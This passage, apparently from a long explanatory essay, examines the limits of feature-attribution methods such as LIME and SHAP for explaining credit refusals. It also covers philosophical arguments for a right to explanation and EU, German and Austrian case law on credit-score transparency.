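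Tests of explanations have the same limitation. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method rated least important and measured how much the model's output changed. If a method rates features well, the output should barely change. LIME and Kernel SHAP did best when the features were set to zero, while plain gradients did best when random noise was added. This pattern held for data on life expectancy and home-equity credit applications. A supplier that chooses the test can therefore influence which method scores best.

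Han and colleagues advise choosing the neighbourhood first and then the method that fits it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model instead, by letting developers control during training how much the methods disagree. That would spare a lender from choosing between conflicting lists. But agreement between two methods does not prove that either is faithful, because both can make the same mistake. Either way, the applicant sees only one list, without the neighbourhood or the lists that the lender set aside.

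### Correct values and mistaken conclusions

An applicant who reads "number of recent inquiries" in a refusal letter will probably conclude that fewer inquiries would have helped. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether attributions support such conclusions. Its main theorem covers methods, including SHAP, that have two properties. The first is local accuracy, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. The second is that when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

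When a model uses only income, the SHAP value for income is the applicant's score minus the average score. If the applicant's approval score is 0.3 and the average is 0.5, the value is −0.2. In one such model, the score might rise as income increases from the applicant's level, while in another it might dip first and recover at much higher incomes. Both models can produce an applicant score of 0.3 and an average of 0.5, so the applicant cannot tell from −0.2 whether a small raise would help.

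The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a reader has some rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, whether the score rises or falls with a feature near the applicant. Let *p* be the rule's lowest chance of being right among all the models in which the score rises, and *q* its lowest chance among those in which it falls. Then

p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to behave differently outside the applicant's immediate surroundings, and neural networks of moderate size meet this requirement. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore warn that a positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, and that an attribution of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. They cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers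 took near-zero values to mean that an eligibility rule made no difference to survival.

A guarantee has to hold for even the worst model in a class, and a lender's model may be much easier to explain reliably. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary neural networks on eight public datasets, including one on credit approval. They raised and lowered one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range, recorded which direction increased the output, and checked whether the attributions predicted that direction. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all of these experiments, and in almost all of a second set that tested whether a feature mattered at all. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because both tests concern how the model treats cases very similar to the one being explained, while SHAP also draws on people who differ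 greatly from it.

SHAP divides the gap between a model's output for one case and an average output among the features. It can do this correctly and still be a poor guide to how the output would respond if a feature changed. Using it to answer that second question is the mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered cases to answer it. In one of their examples, with ten features and a limit on how fast the model's output can change, about 20,000 runs detect over 90 per cent of the models that are sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms. A lender can run such tests, but an applicant with a letter has no access to the model and must trust that the lender checked whether fewer inquiries would have raised the score.

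### What an explanation can rule out

Günther and colleagues set a lower bar in their work on informative explanations. They ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model could predict for anyone else. Let F be the set of models that the lender might be using, as far as the applicant knows, f the model it does use, and x₀ the applicant's file. After the decision, and then after the explanation, the applicant can reduce F to

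F_predict = all models g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all models in F_predict for which the same explanation at x₀ is valid.

The explanation is *informative* if, for a random sample of other people, there is a nonzero probability that the models in F_explain can produce fewer patterns of predictions than those in F_predict. If it is uninformative, every pattern possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

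Suppose the applicant knows that the score is a straight-line function of income. Many lines fit the applicant's own score, but only one also has the right slope, and that line gives the score at every other income. If the line may have tiny wiggles, however, the slope at the applicant's exact income may belong to a wiggle, so it no longer rules out any scores for other people.

SHAP has the same problem with decision trees of unlimited depth, where depth is the number of yes-or-no questions on the way to an output. An applicant's SHAP values depend on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as an income of £30,127.46. If the features are continuous, almost certainly no one else in a random sample will share one. A deep enough tree can isolate the cases that do in very thin slices and give them whatever outputs produce the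 same SHAP values, without changing the predictions for anyone in the sample. The explanation is therefore compatible with any pattern of predictions for the sample.

A limit on depth removes this freedom. A tree with at most three questions in a row has at most eight outputs. If the applicant and seven other people all have different scores, they use all eight, leaving none for the thin slices. The SHAP values then rule out some patterns of scores for the other seven people.

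The negative result also holds for additive models whose feature contributions can be trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP recovers each contribution exactly. An applicant may learn that an income of £30,000 contributes −0.2, but the contribution at £30,100 could still be anything.

How informative a counterfactual is depends on whether it is strong, meaning certain to be the nearest change that would alter the decision. An applicant with an income of £30,000 might learn that £45,000 would have been enough. If the model can be any differentiable function (one with a slope everywhere), its score may rise above the cut-off at £45,000 and drop below it again at £45,001, so the applicant has learned the outcome for only one imaginary person. If £45,000 is certain to be the nearest change, the applicant also knows that any smaller change would have failed, whatever the model. Practical software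 usually produces only weak counterfactuals, which lack this guarantee.

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations of the same kind, so a regulator who collected a thousand letters could not rule out any pattern of predictions with certainty. They leave open whether a large collection could make some patterns improbable, which is closer to how a regulator would reason.

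The negative theorems concern classes of models with no limit on their complexity, whereas real models are limited. The SHAP theorem also assumes continuous features, but credit files contain counts, such as the number of late payments, that many people share. Still, a limit on complexity can be too loose to be of much use. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* includes credit models that add up 200 trees, each at most five questions deep. Written as a single tree, such a model could be up to 1,000 questions deep. SHAP is formally informative under that limit, but it has so many possible outputs that the explanation might exclude very little. The definition only determines whether an explanation is informative, and Günther and colleagues leave the question of how informative it is to future research.

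They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful to developers. When LIME listed "Posting" and "Host" as signs of atheism, the developers could check the list by deleting those words and running the classifier again. For this purpose, an explanation only has to suggest something worth testing, and a wrong suggestion does little harm. The applicant cannot run the test and may spend two years saving because of a wrong suggestion.

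A lender can make the letter more informative by adding facts about the model. Suppose the letter states that the score at £45,000 is 0.60, that the cut-off is 0.50, and that the score changes by at most 0.02 for each £1,000 of income. The score then cannot fall below the cut-off within £5,000 of that income, so any income from £40,000 to £50,000 would have been enough if nothing else changed. The applicant can now tell that a raise of £10,000 would have been enough, instead of £15,000. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards as a format for such facts. The lender has to establish them from the model, because neither the applicant nor the explanation software can derive them from the counterfactual.

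## Why people might be owed an explanation, and how accurate it must be

Establishing such facts costs a lender money and may give refused applicants grounds to dispute the decision. A lender has little reason to do it unless it owes them an explanation. Some laws require one, but philosophers ask whether the lender would owe one even without those laws. Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, note that research on explainable AI has paid much more attention to what explanations are than to why anyone should get one. The reason for giving an explanation affects what it has to contain and how accurate it has to be.

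### Informed self-advocacy

As part of school reforms that began in 2009, Washington, D.C. used a complex, proprietary model called IMPACT to help decide which teachers to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) uses the case to argue for a moral right to explanation, which would apply to opaque bureaucracies as well as to algorithms.

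The right to an explanation protects what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, meaning people's ability to influence an institution's rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. This ability matters most when people cannot reasonably avoid the institution because it can coerce them or controls something they need, which can include credit. Vredenburgh also requires that explanations protect this ability better than the alternatives do, without overburdening the decision-maker.

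People might be owed two kinds of explanation. A *normative* explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, which people need in order to object to the rule or how it is applied. A *causal* explanation states the rule and what people generally have to do to satisfy it, so that they can plan. For example, a lender might state that it favours applicants with little debt relative to their income, explain why it takes this as a sign that they will repay, and describe what tends to help people repay.

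Vredenburgh asks for general rules, backed by reasons and by research on what causes people to repay. LIME and SHAP don't provide these, because they describe how one score came about. General rules can be enough to expose a mistake. In the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used software that spread each welfare claimant's yearly income evenly over the year, and it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these errors without knowing how the software had processed their own files.

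The reasons for a rule can matter as much as the rule. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people would not have complained, because they could not have told whether using such a score was objectionable. A borrower given "number of recent inquiries" as a reason is in a similar position if they don't know why the lender thinks inquiries matter.

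### Legitimate authority

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) starts from the political community instead of the individual. Lazar defines governing as settling, applying and enforcing the rules by which an institution works. For this power to be acceptable, those who hold it must follow proper procedures and have a right to it, even if their results are good, and any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they meet both requirements. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of its choices. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up litter cannot prove the appointment, so it is doubtful that the passer-by has any reason to obey.

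For a computer system, Lazar's requirement means that the decision-maker must be able to show:

- which rules the system applies, and whether programmers altered them to suit the software
- what data the developers used, so that citizens can judge whether it is appropriate evidence
- whether the system treats like cases alike
- whether a slightly different input, or an equally good model, would have given a different result
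- whether it relies on correlations where the decision calls for causes
- who designed it, and who authorised them to do so.

A feature attribution helps a little in understanding the system's reasons. A counterfactual explanation can help to compare like cases, for example by changing only a person's race, although other features may act as proxies for race. Neither shows where the data came from or who authorised the system. *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, compares a partial view of a model to a snapshot of ground that looks flat but is part of a mountain, and warns that it is hard to be sure from such views what process was followed.

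Lazar does not ask institutions to explain the technical workings of their models. They can also give sensitive explanations to the public's representatives, which reduces the risk of applicants gaming the system. The argument applies most clearly to courts and public agencies. Lazar counts credit decisions as one way companies exercise power, but a lender with many competitors governs its applicants much less than a court governs a defendant, if at all.

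### Due process and respect

A defendant may accept the rule and the court's authority but dispute the facts. Lazar describes due process as allowing someone facing an adverse decision to see the evidence and reasons for it and to defend themselves. The explanation therefore has to identify the evidence used in this case, not just describe the system in general, and it has to arrive while the person can still respond. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, base rights to explanation in court on procedural justice and the values of contestation.

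Respect is a reason to explain a decision even to someone who can do nothing about it. A judge gives reasons to the losing side whether or not it can appeal. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, are sceptical of many demands for transparency, but they accept that it can be valuable in itself and not only as a way to overturn decisions. An explanation owed out of respect must be honest and understandable, but it need not be useful. A lender that gives a believable reason it knows to be false wrongs the applicant even if the refusal was correct.

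### Other ways to the same ends

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people often want it as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. On this view, they can pursue those ends directly, and treating interpretability as the goal leads them to overlook other solutions.

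The objection is strong in lending. A regulator looking for discrimination can compare refusal rates across thousands of applications, which will reveal more than reading letters that give two reasons each. The regulator can also check whether the model predicts default by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later repaid. An applicant who suspects a false entry needs to see the credit file. None of these checks depends on a surrogate, so they avoid the instability and disagreement that researchers have found in LIME and SHAP.

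Vredenburgh concedes part of this. Unfairness is hard to detect in a single case, so US discrimination law relies on statistical patterns. Regulators treat a hiring procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's. But the employer must then justify the procedure, and that justification is a normative explanation. Krishnan's argument is therefore a strong objection to feature lists as a remedy for discrimination, but a much weaker objection to the claim that institutions owe people their reasons, because justification is one of the ends Krishnan wants to pursue directly.

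Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) agree in *No right to an explanation* that explanations sometimes serve important purposes, but think a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

### The double-standard debate

Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics expect more of algorithms than of people. A loan officer may decide within seconds, influenced by an applicant's clothes, and sincerely cite other reasons afterwards. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent to support it. Nobody asks either of them to describe how their brain worked. People explain each other's actions by citing beliefs and desires, for example that someone stayed at home on a Saturday night because they wanted to save for a house. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should be pitched at a similar level.

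They do support a right to explanation, and they welcome surrogates as a way to satisfy it. One of their examples, taken from another study, is a car insurer's list of factors such as age, driving experience and trips at night, with plus and minus signs showing how each affects the predicted chance of an accident. They would accept a stricter standard for algorithms that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

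Psychologists have also studied why people demand more transparency from algorithms than from other people. Young (2022) reports that Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the difference to people's mistaken belief that they understand how others decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides the double standard argument into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. The second premise is open to doubt, because if loan officers and models are equally opaque, perhaps both should be more transparent. Lazar also points out that institutions can explain which procedure their officials followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated like cases alike, without analysing anyone's private motives. Institutions could explain the same things about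 an algorithm.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard that demands more transparency from algorithms than from people. They share with Zerilli and colleagues the principle that decisions should be as transparent as feasible at a reasonable cost. More transparency is feasible for algorithms because engineers can inspect and change an algorithm more easily than a brain. Engineers are also more responsible for what the algorithm does.

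Their example is the Lion Air crash that killed 189 people. An explanation in terms of beliefs would be that the aircraft's stability system "believed" the plane was climbing, so it pushed the nose down. This omits the design fault. The system relied heavily on one sensor, and that sensor had failed.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some networks have no "beliefs" that anyone could report. In an image classifier, a decisive internal feature might multiply the seventh power of one pixel's value by the cube root of another's, along with other terms. A surrogate may approximate this feature in ordinary words, but nobody can verify that the approximation captures it, because nobody knows what the feature means.

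This argument is weaker for credit models, because their inputs, such as income and late payments, already have everyday meanings. A lender can also compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's, even if it cannot interpret every internal feature. The argument from feasibility is more persuasive. A lender can easily rerun a model on the same application with one fact changed. Nobody can run this test on a loan officer, who would remember the first decision, but that does not excuse the lender from running it on the model.

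### Surrogates as idealisations

A surrogate simple enough to read cannot match a complicated model everywhere, so some of what it implies will be false. Rudin, a critic of post-hoc methods, wrote in 2019 that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists routinely use *idealisations*, intentional distortions in a theory or model. For example, physicists treat the molecules of a gas as points that do not attract one another, and can still explain why heating the gas in a sealed container raises its pressure.

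Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this comparison to defend surrogates against the objection that they merely rationalise decisions. For Fleisher, a good explanation enables the people concerned to understand why the system decided as it did. A surrogate can do this without matching the model perfectly or working in a similar way. Fleisher's conference abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, adds the condition "when things go well".

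An idealised explanation works well only if its users know what it leaves out. Physicists know that the ideal gas model ignores the size of molecules and becomes inaccurate at high pressure. In the guarantor example, the surrogate with the narrowest neighbourhood gave the missing guarantor all the weight. This idealisation helps someone who knows that it covers only one change at a time, but an applicant who does not know this may conclude that income and debt are irrelevant and never try to pass both tests. The standard US refusal letter lists the reasons for the refusal but not what the calculation left out.

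How much error is acceptable in a surrogate depends on why the lender owes the explanation.

| Reason for explaining | An approximation that could be good enough | An error that would defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| To help people plan | A rule of thumb that holds for people in the applicant's position | Recommending a change that would not help |
| To allow a defence | A plain summary of the evidence and how it counted | Omitting evidence that affected the outcome |
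| To allow public oversight | A simplified account of the whole system | Describing the system well for most people but badly for one group |
| To show respect | A short account that the decision-maker admits is partial | Giving a reason that the decision-maker knows is false |

A small average error does not rule out any of the mistakes in the last column, such as omitting the one fact a defendant needed to dispute.

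Vredenburgh holds that false explanations are useless or harmful to the people who rely on them, but accepts rules that are only approximately true of a complex process. How much approximation Vredenburgh accepts depends on the stakes. When a high-stakes decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, Vredenburgh would prohibit an opaque procedure that gives them no chance to learn how to comply with its rules. Vredenburgh allows more approximation when the institution is distributing benefits.

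### What made the difference, and who can tell

An explanation can also fail by naming the wrong factors. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2024) asks what a right to explanation would entitle people to. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) say Taylor argues that explanations of algorithms may take too little account of context or miss the factors that made the difference to a decision.

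In the guarantor example, for instance, SHAP ranked the missing guarantor last when it used the second reference population, although adding a guarantor was the only single change that would have secured the loan.

The decisive factor may be the lender's threshold rather than a feature of the applicant. The Wells Fargo applicant would have got the card if the bank had set its threshold at 0.30 instead of 0.25. Feature attributions don't list the threshold because it is not one of the model's inputs. Huang and Grote note that counterfactual explanations can, under certain conditions, identify the factors that made a difference to a decision. But these explanations also usually vary only the applicant's features, so they usually miss the threshold.

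Grote and Paulo (2025; also summarised in Huang and Grote) doubt that the people affected could use even a good explanation. Interpreting one correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, and lay readers are unlikely to have enough of either. Professionals can misread explanations too, like the doctor who misread a negative SHAP value for age.

Vredenburgh proposes giving people free access to experts. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants denied for "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker to tell them which paper or signature was missing. A similar adviser could explain to a borrower what a SHAP value means. But to check the explanation, the adviser would need access to the model or to the lender's own tests.

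### Explaining a score and justifying its use

An explanation with none of these faults may still leave open whether the decision-maker should have used the score. Huang and Grote reserve the word *justification* for this question, which concerns the use of a model for everyone it scores rather than one decision. Part of the answer is whether the model is reliable, which experts establish mainly from its track record. The rest is moral and includes whether the model is fair to the people it scores and whether it predicts the right thing.

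A hypothetical hospital offers extra care to patients whose predicted costs for the coming year exceed £5,000. Its model starts with £1,000, then adds half of what the hospital spent on the patient last year and £800 for each chronic illness. Two patients have the same three chronic illnesses and are equally unwell. The hospital spent £8,000 on one last year, so the model predicts costs of £7,400 and that patient gets the extra care. The hospital spent only £2,000 on the other, who could not take time off work for appointments, so the model predicts costs of £4,400 and that patient is refused the extra care.

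The hospital can explain this result perfectly. The model is a sum that anyone can check, so no surrogate is needed. The other patient scored £3,000 lower than the patient who got the care, and last year's spending accounts for the whole difference. The counterfactual explanation is also exact, since the other patient would have qualified if the hospital had spent just over £3,200 on them. The model may even predict next year's costs accurately, because someone who still cannot get to appointments will continue to cost the hospital little.

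But the hospital meant to help the patients who need care most, and it rejected one of them because that patient had received too little care. Huang and Grote list the use of health costs as a stand-in for health needs among several notorious cases of developers choosing a poor target for prediction. A more faithful explanation would not solve the problem. The hospital would have to show that spending tracks need, for example by comparing spending with independent measures of illness, and these two patients are evidence that spending does not track need.

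Correct decisions can also lack a proper explanation. Lazar argues that showing a decision was right does not establish how the institution reached it or whether it had the authority to make it. Lazar is more tolerant of opacity in medicine, where trials can show that an unexplained treatment works. *An uninterpretable right* similarly argues that counterfactuals and related techniques do not turn a statistical inference into a legitimate decision.

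Explanation and justification also put the burden on different people. A patient who uses an explanation to contest a decision has to find the error in it, but Huang and Grote hold that the developers and the institution have to show that the model is reliable. They suggest that experts, rather than ordinary people, evaluate the model and publish the results in a short document called a model card. The hospital's card would have to include the fact that the model predicts costs and a defence of using it to ration care.

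## The right to an explanation in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, gives some people a legal right to an explanation of decisions made about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed it in February 2025, and in 2026 the highest courts in Austria and Germany ruled on who can use it. The GDPR does not name LIME, SHAP or any other explanation method, so a company that relies on one has to judge it against a few general phrases in the regulation and how courts have interpreted them.

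### The text and the dispute about it

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

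Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask whether it makes automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22 and, "at least in those cases", obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only Recital 71 explicitly mentions an explanation, and it gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Recitals introduce EU legislation and help courts interpret it, but they are not binding by themselves.

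Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in a 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that the legislators had put the explanation in a recital and left it out of Article 22. Articles 13 and 14, which cover what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data, refer to "the logic involved". Because the organisation has not yet made a decision at that point, they took the phrase to cover only how a system works in general.

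Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that general and individual explanations were as separate as Wachter and colleagues assumed, because someone who knows how a system works and what data it received can often tell why it produced a particular result. If Wachter and colleagues were right, a lender would only need to send every refused applicant the same general explanation.

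### When a score counts as a decision

Credit bureaus could also avoid explaining refusals. SCHUFA, a large German bureau, calculates a credit score, and a bank then decides whether to lend. The bank could refer a refused applicant to SCHUFA, which could answer that it had only supplied a probability. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), compares this to a game of ping-pong in which nobody takes responsibility.

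In December 2023, the CJEU held in *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21) that a credit bureau makes an automated decision simply by calculating a score, provided that a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), Article 22 therefore prohibits this kind of scoring unless an exception applies. The judgment also made the bureau responsible for explaining the score, which is sensible because the bank may not know how the bureau calculated it. But another law firm, Arthur Cox, notes that the Court did not decide how much a person may learn about the logic behind the score.

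### What the bureau has to explain

The CJEU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit bureau, had rated her not creditworthy. The bureau told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, the opposite of what the phone company had seen.

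An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the bureau had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had complied, although the bureau had told CK nothing more. CK went back to court, and the judges asked an expert what the bureau would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the bureau had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the bureau would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

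The CJEU confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and the result it produced, so a general leaflet is not enough. The Court required the bureau to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach a specific result, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. It did not adopt the expert's list. Sending someone a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation does not meet the Court's standard, because most people could not follow either. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the bureau used. A bureau also cannot avoid this duty by claiming that its model is too complicated to explain.

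The judges reached this standard partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, and to "relevant" in Romanian. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. More importantly, they concluded that the information's main purpose is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision.

The Court also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian judges could find it sufficient for the bureau to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. However, the Court left the decision to the Austrian judges, and the suggestion is not part of its formal ruling.

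The Austrian judges had also worried that companies could give false explanations if nobody could check them. Under the CJEU's ruling, CK could check the data held about her and obtain the credit profile the phone company had received, and the bureau had to explain why that profile differed from the score it had sent her. But the Court did not say that CK must be able to test the explanation herself, which would have required the formula or other people's scores. The bureau has to describe the procedure it actually used, and usually only a court or regulator with access to the model can find out whether it has done so.

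### Who weighs trade secrets

Austrian law at the time generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that this rule was incompatible with the GDPR, under which a national legislature cannot decide the outcome of every case in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the information to the competent court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the applicant can see.

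This changed the position of German credit bureaus considerably. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated the score formula, the weighting of its elements and the formation of comparison groups as protected secrets, according to Blasek (2025). In April 2025, two months after the CJEU's judgment, a court in Bayreuth still described the algorithms and weights as trade secrets under the existing case law (LG Bayreuth, 2025). The bureau in that case would say only that reported defaults and insolvencies, and frequent changes of address, lowered a score.

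Blasek calls SCHUFA's scoring a black box for legal reasons, and gives logistic regression as an example of the statistical methods that German law accepted. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum into a probability, so a bureau that uses it can read each item's contribution directly from the model, without LIME or Kernel SHAP. Applicants cannot follow the score because the bureau keeps the weights secret.

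### An actual refusal

The right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions with significant effects, so national courts have had to decide what an applicant must show. The Austrian case began with a request in April 2021 and reached Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, in 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score at a credit bureau in April 2019. Companies run these checks before letting customers pay by invoice or in instalments, and a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal. The data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the score, and a lower court upheld the order without establishing whether the company had refused the man anything.

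The bureau objected that it should not have to explain a score merely because the score might have influenced a decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime". On 11 June 2026, the judges agreed and set aside the lower court's judgment. They held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to information about a score behind a concrete decision, and that the possibility of harm is not enough. The fact that the bureau's customers generally relied on its scores did not change this.

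Germany's Federal Court of Justice took the same position on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25), but made the decisive link easier to prove. Pfitzer's *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes a man who received a letter from SCHUFA in October 2023 with a table of the scores the bureau had sent to its customers over the previous twelve months. For enquiries from the same bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the letter did not explain why.

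A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that most influenced the man's score, whether or not the score had harmed him. The federal judges disagreed, holding that the person must have been significantly affected. In their view, SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, but that decision significantly affects the person only if someone else relies heavily on the score when deciding about a contract. The man's "base score" of 20.22 per cent may therefore fall outside the right, because SCHUFA says it calculates base scores only for the people concerned and does not send them to anyone else.

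An applicant usually cannot see how a bank reached its decision, and the federal judges thought six German appeal courts had set the standard of proof too high. Under the new rule, the applicant must show that the bureau sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision soon followed. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and the bureau has to cast doubt on this. The bureau cannot do this merely by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice.

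Hubrig welcomes the presumption, comparing it to inferring lightning from thunder, but objects to the requirement of a refusal. Because people can look into the method only after they have lost the loan or the flat, Hubrig argues, a right that should let citizens examine the systems that rate them becomes a way to limit damage. The text of Article 15 supports the courts, since it ties the information to decisions covered by Article 22. The objection is still serious if, as Vredenburgh argues, people need explanations in order to plan, because someone who wants to improve a poor score before applying for a mortgage has no refusal to show.

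The German presumption would not have helped the Austrian man either. It connects a refusal to a score, but the applicant still has to prove the refusal.

### Ratings, weights and the limits of secrecy

The Federal Court of Justice also considered what SCHUFA would have to explain if the applicants could show that the scores had affected them. SCHUFA groups its information into "data types", which include general data (such as date of birth and gender), past payment defaults, recent credit activity, current use of credit and the length of the credit history (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). In its 2023 letters, SCHUFA rated each type on a scale from "++" to "–".

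The judges held that such ratings are not a sufficient explanation. SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weighs the data types against each other. It would also have to explain obvious inconsistencies, such as widely differing scores for the same person. SCHUFA argued that this would reveal its algorithm, but the judges rejected secrecy as a blanket defence and, like the CJEU, required a court or authority to weigh the competing interests.

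SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals. The federal judges set aside the orders against it and sent the cases back to Dresden, where the court must establish whether each score affected a contract. The applicants must also rewrite parts of their claims, because it was too vague to ask for the criteria that influence a score "most strongly" or about the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly how informative it is. Pfitzer reports that the judges considered the scientific soundness of a scoring model to be outside the GDPR's right of access. An applicant who wants to contest a score may therefore learn how SCHUFA weighed a short credit history without learning how well the score predicts default, which Huang and Grote would count as part of justifying its use.

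Regulators can act without waiting for these lawsuits. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. Software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit records, and the company had failed to explain the refusals properly when the customers asked. Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 over a similar refusal, after the bank gave the customer only general information about its scoring.

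### Newer rights for borrowers and people affected by AI

Two newer EU laws also contain a right to an explanation, with different conditions.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A decision relies on a high-risk AI system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
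| Who must explain | Whoever made the automated decision, which can be a credit bureau | The lender | The organisation using the system |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| From when | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | August 2026 or December 2027, depending on the interpretation |

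The directive fills some of the gaps in the GDPR. Its right to an explanation applies even if the decision was not *solely* automated, so a lender cannot avoid it by having a loan officer confirm the model's recommendation. The borrower can also ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that bought the score from a bureau will need the bureau's help to explain it. But the directive does not cover every contract for which a bureau supplies a score. CK's phone contract was for a continuing service, not a loan, so a customer in the same position today would still depend mainly on the GDPR.

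Member states had to pass legislation implementing the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply it a year later, according to a summary by the Austrian Parliament. On the day it began to apply, Germany also brought in a new scoring provision, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation vzbv, describes the section as the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring and says it makes the transparency requirements more specific.

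The German data protection authorities are more guarded. In *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), their joint conference treats section 37a only as an exception to the GDPR's ban on automated decisions in Article 22, so a credit bureau still needs a legal basis in the GDPR itself for processing anyone's data. The exception does not remove the right to an explanation. The Federal Court of Justice held that this right applies whether or not the automated decision was lawful, so an applicant can ask for an explanation of a lawful score.

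Besides credit, the AI Act's high-risk list includes certain systems used in employment, education, welfare and the courts. Article 86 applies to most of that list, but generally not to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device, since the Act deals with such products separately. The right in Article 86 is available only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so refused borrowers will often have to rely on the directive or the GDPR instead.

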